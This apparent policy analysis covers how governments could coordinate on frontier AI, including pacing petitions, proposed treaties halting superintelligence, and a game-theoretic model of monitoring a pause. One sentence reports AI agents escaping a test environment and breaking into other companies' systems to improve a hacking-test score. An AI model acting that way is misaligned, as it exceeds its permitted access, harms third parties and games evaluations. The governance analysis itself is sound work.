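In the model, the coalition that can proceed with 20 of its 30 members is faster than the two governments because it doesn't have to wait for its slowest members. The model leaves out the extra time real coalitions need to find members and write a draft, and the fact that governments often refuse outright instead of answering late. It also leaves out the main advantage of talks between the United States and China, which is that only these two governments can make promises about most frontier developers. When time is short, two-party talks are therefore better for restraining those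 developers, but they have no clear advantage for setting a common rule for buyers or testers.

Two American decisions on access to models show how little time other governments may have to react. In June 2026 a US order, later lifted, cut foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British testing institute, which led to a 17-day interruption. One round of answers in the 20-of-30 coalition would take about 15 days, so its members might just have agreed on a response before that interruption ended. Thirty governments that needed unanimity would have taken eight weeks.

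Existing institutions are slower than either. The EU needed eight months to amend its AI Act, longer than the June order lasted, and the ten-member testing network took more than a year and a half to write its first guidance. A coalition that wanted to respond jointly to such a decision would have to agree beforehand on what each member would do. For example, a country that keeps its access could run tests for those that lose it, if its contracts allow this.

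### How long the proposed strategies would take

Think tanks offered middle powers several strategies in the autumn of 2026. In October the Carnegie Endowment set out four scenarios, defined by the speed of AI progress and the gap between the best models and the cheap ones. These two variables largely determine how much a country loses without access to the best models. If cheap models are L months behind and time horizons double every d months, the best models' horizon is 2^(L/d) times as long as the cheap models' horizon.

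| | Cheap models 6 months behind | Cheap models 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons double every 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| Horizons double every 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |

When cheap models are only six months behind the frontier, a government should not spend a year negotiating for access to a particular model, because a cheap equivalent would arrive first. It might still want guaranteed access to each new model as it appears, above all for cyber defence, where an attacker with the best model could exploit the gap. A middle power can wait and concentrate on using AI well if progress is slower and the gap is small. If progress is fast and the gap is wide, it needs an agreement with a supplier before a crisis, and a treaty negotiated in the usual way would come too late.

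An argument from Australia is that middle powers can draft standards that rivals will not propose to each other. A government that proposes a limit to its rival may look weak, or seem to have chosen a limit that suits its own companies. The rival has less reason for suspicion if a third country writes the text. Belgium's clause on nuclear inspections worked partly in this way. The 2026 talks have left out several texts that middle powers could draft, including a list of reportable incidents, a form for reporting them and a definition of a major military operation.

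Drafting is probably the quickest of the strategies to start, since a small group of experts could write a list of incidents within weeks. It is much less certain when the draft would have any influence, because both powers would first have to want one. The leaders' meeting in Miami is now less than two weeks away, which is too soon for a text that does not already exist. Neutrality is another difficulty, since Australia is a military ally of the United States. Beijing might prefer a draft from Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, or one sponsored by all four countries.

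Chatham House argued in October for British-led coordination among middle powers. Britain already has a respected testing institute and will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, so it could begin at once. Sharing warnings and test results could bring benefits within weeks, but a common position that every member must approve might take as long as the testing network's guidance. Britain would also be a vulnerable leader because its own access to American models depends on Washington's consent, so the coalition would be safer if several members could run the tests.

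Under a Brookings proposal from September, middle powers would pool their purchasing. Ten countries that each account for 2% of a developer's sales would together make up a fifth of its business. They could use that combined share to demand early access for testers or notice before a service ends. Pooling would take longer than coordination because governments would have to align their budgets and procurement rules, and they would have the most leverage when contracts came up for renewal. A contract would also have to cover successor models.

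Pooled purchasing gives buyers influence over companies, but companies cannot deliver what their own government forbids. The June order would have overridden such a contract. Purchasing could still affect American policy indirectly, because a developer that stood to lose a fifth of its sales would have reason to lobby against the next order.

The columnist Gideon Rachman was more doubtful about the middle powers' prospects in November, and there are strong grounds for doubt. The countries most often named as partners disagree about how closely to follow the United States, and a supplier can offer one of them privileged access in return for leaving the group. Acting together also takes time that these countries may not have, especially if AI advances quickly.

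These doubts are a stronger objection to pooled purchasing than to drafting. A buyers' group loses much of its bargaining power when a large member leaves, but a sound definition of an AI incident remains useful even if only three countries worked on it. Those three would still need the United States or China to adopt it. Both have a reason to do so, because their officials have announced a channel without deciding when to use it.

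## Proposals to slow AI development until agreements can form

Diplomats would have more time if AI advanced more slowly. In the second half of 2026, employees and leaders of the biggest AI companies called for a way to "pace" development, which means slowing it deliberately without necessarily stopping it. Researchers have also drafted treaties that would halt the most dangerous work.

Even a partial slowdown would matter a great deal to a negotiation. If time horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, they would grow about 23-fold over three years of talks (2^(36/8)) instead of 500-fold. But rivals will slow down together only if they agree to, and a stricter slowdown is harder to agree on.

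### What AI company employees asked for in July

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried mainly that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results. They added that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down first.

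The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. More than 1,300 people had signed by 4 August, when US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026).

The AI workers described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan quotes a policy specialist who had spoken to many of them and found that they wanted the option to slow down later, with third-party support. A company could then slow down knowing that its competitors had done the same.

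The request was more urgent because, a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. Altman also said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

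The statement is good evidence that many people who build frontier models consider the pace dangerous. It is much weaker evidence that their employers would accept limits, because asking a government to develop tools does not commit any company to using them.

### What company leaders promised in September

In mid-September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to examine training as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

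*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dario Amodei's competitors responded. Altman committed OpenAI to the same evaluator access that Amodei had promised at Anthropic. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore both made a specific promise, to give access to evaluators who can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

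The companies also had no common definition of pacing. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) point out that it could mean a limit on what models can do, on how much computing power goes into research, or on how companies divide their resources between current products and new systems. They report that President Trump was not interested and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's position may change if its own companies see dangerous behaviour in their models.

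On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Days later, The Star reported that Trump had refused to go further with Beijing on AI safety, although the two countries had just agreed on a channel for AI incidents (2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

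The employees' statement and the accord were only nine weeks apart, less than the typical time between one developer's model releases. The accord had no foreign signatories, so middle powers had no say in rules for models that their citizens use.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. By then, outside evaluators had begun work at his company, Anthropic. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Yet in June Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The two positions are consistent only if the pause is reserved for an emergency.

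In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Limiting the pace of development for every company might protect Anthropic's lead, which gives governments a reason to set the limit themselves.

### A halt led by the United States and China

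The most detailed plan for a binding halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation. It believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if built with anything like current methods. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence.

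The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with the treaty's limits on AI research.

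Scher and colleagues propose phasing in the agreement slowly until the full set of controls is in place. This would give governments time to locate chips and test inspection methods, but the strictest limits might not take effect until AI has advanced further.

An executive council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, which might include the Netherlands because of its chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues want few states to have a say in changing the terms, so that the terms can change quickly. This is a reasonable way to gain speed, but it would leave most middle powers where the non-nuclear states were in 1967, when they could comment on a text whose main terms the superpowers had already settled.

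Scher and colleagues expect the two leaders to attract other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to impose sanctions on those that refuse. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also accept that it would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and that it could expose sensitive information to inspectors.

### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

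Another plan would let middle powers begin on their own by signing a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence. They would use economic pressure to bring the superpowers into an inspection system like the one Scher and colleagues designed. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population.

Waiting for that threshold protects early members, because they don't have to confront a superpower while the group is still weak. The population condition would be harder to meet. The EU, Japan, the UK, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce about 30% of the world's GDP but have only about 9% of its people. They would need India, which stayed out of the NPT and blocked the test ban in Geneva, or several other populous countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

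Once the agreement was in force, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the inspection system pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly escalate from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would specify in advance which research triggered each penalty, so members could respond without negotiating each time. This would be a serious advantage because a new model may appear every few months.

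In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence against dangerous AI research by arguing that it amounted to an imminent armed attack. This would be a very large step in international law, since the UN Charter recognises self-defence when an armed attack occurs. Threatening a nuclear-armed country in this way would also be dangerous.

The plan depends on early adoption because its penalties have to outweigh what a superpower expects to gain. Today a government that chose to race would be sure to suffer economic losses but unsure of the reward. As AI takes over more of the research, that government might become confident that it was close to a permanent advantage over every rival and accept enormous but temporary losses to get it.

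Let c be the yearly cost of isolation, t the number of years until the government expects to succeed, p its estimate of the chance of success and V the value of success. Isolation deters it only if

c × t > p × V

Suppose each year of effort costs 5 (c) and success is worth 100 (V). A government that expects to need ten years and has a 20% chance of success by its own estimate faces a cost of 50 for an expected gain of 20, so it has reason to stop. If it instead expects to need two years and puts its chance at 60%, the cost is 10 and the expected gain is 60. These numbers are invented, but automation would plausibly both raise the chance of success (p) and shorten the time needed (t).

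The speed this proposal requires is a serious weakness. The Council of Europe's AI convention demands far less, yet it had only one ratification two years after it opened for signature. Coalition members would also have to give up many of the best AI services before anyone else did. The coalition seems most feasible if it is narrower and led by the few countries that control equipment AI developers cannot easily replace.

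### Limits first, exit terms later

A country asked to stop developing AI will want to know when it can start again. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared how treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, naval forces and the environment end. No treaty set criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

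Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a treaty that limits the computing power used to train a model. The limit would bind them from the first stage for a fixed period, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which they could safely raise it. This reverses the order of the ozone treaties, in which governments first promised to cooperate and added limits later. Setting limits first suits a fast-moving technology better, because the limit already applies while experts argue about what would make further development safe.

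A fixed period might also make the treaty easier to accept. In Fearon's bargaining model, states haggle less over an agreement that will expire, and Finke's plan postpones one of the most technical disputes. But governments would still have to agree on the limit itself, and a government that distrusted the new organisation might refuse to let it decide when the limit could rise.

Finke would allow a party to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He arrived at that figure by imagining a country outside the treaty that had acquired enough chips to match the leading members and was starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If construction became faster, the notice period would have to shrink.

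He also sees a problem with a fixed end date. Developers could use the wait to prepare for a rapid restart, for example by accumulating chips. Those chips could also help a government that wanted to cheat before the limit expired.

### How growing computing power shortens the response window

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examined this danger with a mathematical model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Gan asked how long a pause could last before one side had too little time to respond to cheating. This response window runs from when a rival secretly breaks the agreement until the breach becomes decisive, which in the model happens when the follower overtakes the leader.

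The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Its monthly progress is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Gan sets δ at 10.6% a month, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. At the outset it supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower first catches up quickly, but as the gap narrows it has less to learn and must rely on its own research. If that research proceeds at a constant speed a and the gap is G, the follower catches up after

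ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. A follower that initially gets 80% of its progress from diffusion needs about twice as long as its original lag. This fits Gan's starting assumption that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

If both countries pause and comply, the gap between them stays the same, but they keep adding computing power to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that this power doubles every six months and that a fourfold increase doubles the speed of research. A follower that began cheating two years into the pause would start equally far behind but do its own research four times as fast, so it would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The leader would have lost more than half of its time to respond, without any visible change in either country's models.

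Monitoring can deter cheating if it is likely to reveal the breach within that window. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if they end up racing. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side discovers it in time and restarts. It stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If monitoring uncovers cheating at an average rate of m times a month and the window lasts w months, that chance is

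1 − e^(−m × w)

This reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating instead of racing, which is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5. In the base case, monitoring costs each country 27m, so m can be at most about 0.0556. The window must then be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

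| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring cost for each country | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The window shrinks to its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

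| Change from the base case | Last month in which the countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

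Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which makes cooperation more valuable. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. With monitoring at half the cost, the date of 31.8 months is the end of the model's range. If the proposed 36-month pause started any later, it would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

All these dates come from an illustrative calibration. Gan took several figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence about what governments would gain or spend. The model includes only two countries and no middle powers. It also assumes that overtaking the paused leader gives the follower a decisive advantage, even though in Gan's calculation the leader would still reach the most advanced capability first if it restarted on schedule.

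The results depend especially on the assumed payoffs. When Gan used the underlying scenario's much higher risks of catastrophe, cooperation was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In the first six months, racing was so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breach, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The finding that the time available to answer cheating shrinks if computing power grows during a pause and nothing offsets it is more reliable than any of the dates.

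### What this means for a successor treaty

A pause could give governments time to negotiate a permanent agreement, but they would have to finish before the pause stopped being sustainable. Comparing Gan's dates with the history of the NPT suggests that, in the base case, a successor agreement negotiated at the NPT's pace would come too late, though this is an inference and not a result of the model itself. Drafting the NPT took almost 35 months, nearly 16 months longer than the base case allows, and ratification took another 20. A text drafted at that pace would also miss the later dates of 25.5 and 31.8 months.

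Governments could improve their chances by drafting the successor agreement before the pause began, because the time limit Gan describes starts only when development stops. They could also agree at the outset to limit the growth of computing power, which Gan treats as given but which shortens the time available. Companies would resist such a limit because they could serve fewer customers, but it might be easier to check than a ban on research, since only a few factories make new chips.

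Some plans would need much more time than the base case provides. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China agree in 2029, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan suggests that a long pause might survive if the parties tightened the standard for detecting cheating as the response window shrank. The original agreement would have to include those stricter inspections, or negotiators would need new consent just as cooperation was becoming less attractive.

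### Slowing down alone

A company or country that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to pass it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan's estimate is longer, at 12 months, because it accounts for diffusion weakening as the gap closes. Both periods are much shorter than most treaty negotiations.

A country that slows down alone can raise the danger for everyone. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader caps the monthly risk from its AI development, it lowers its own contribution, but the global chance rises to 97% if the follower keeps racing. This is because the cap delays the leader most when AI is already very capable, which lets a less careful rival catch up. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety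 research, the chance falls to 29%. These percentages come from an extreme scenario, but they show that the timing of a slowdown can matter as much as its length.

Financial commitments also make unilateral restraint harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs continued growth to pay for them. Governments have a similar problem, since about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

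Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies start with measures that do not require them to slow down. Each company would name the person responsible for every major decision and publish how long it takes to build a system compared with how long it takes to check one. They examined fifty older forms of oversight and found that almost all began when one party adopted a single rule without waiting for others. Because they studied only mechanisms that lasted, their findings offer little evidence of how often such beginnings fail. Still, a middle power could require these disclosures from companies that sell AI in its market without first persuading the United States or China.

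### Secret work

To verify a pause, inspectors would have to find both hidden chips and hidden research. They could count chips, but research into better training methods leaves far fewer traces. A breakthrough in those methods could let a developer do more with the chips it had already declared. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as nascent and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

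Under the monitoring that deters cheating in Gan's model, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would still have a 68% chance of escaping discovery until it was too late. That much monitoring is enough to deter a government that makes exactly the calculation Gan describes, but not one that overestimates its chances or is desperate. By Gan's formula, reducing the chance of undetected success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring (ln(10)/12, or about 0.19 a month). That would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

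Inspections also have a drawback that Gan leaves out. A country that opens its data centres and research to a rival may reveal military secrets or show the rival how to catch up. The United States and China might therefore reject monitoring that they could easily afford.

### Who would enforce a pause

Scher and colleagues propose enforcing their treaty with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and by disrupting the development of superintelligence if necessary. The United States and China could probably impose these measures on most countries, but not easily on each other. If one of them cheated, the main penalty would be that the other restarted development, which would protect the other's position but end the pause.

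Finke assumes an even weaker arrangement, in which the great powers comply mainly because breaking the treaty would damage their reputation. He also mentions a stronger proposal from other researchers, in which the parties would jointly hold the digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would make enforcement very fast, but it would also let each country shut down an adversary's AI industry, a power that neither superpower seems likely to grant today.

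Middle powers could help make monitoring cheaper. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation last until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9, and the calculation is the same if other countries pay half the cost. Countries with strong testing institutes could also train inspectors and develop monitoring methods that reveal less about what a data centre is doing. The United States and China would still have to admit the inspectors, and a finding against one would lead to a response only if the other was willing to act on it.
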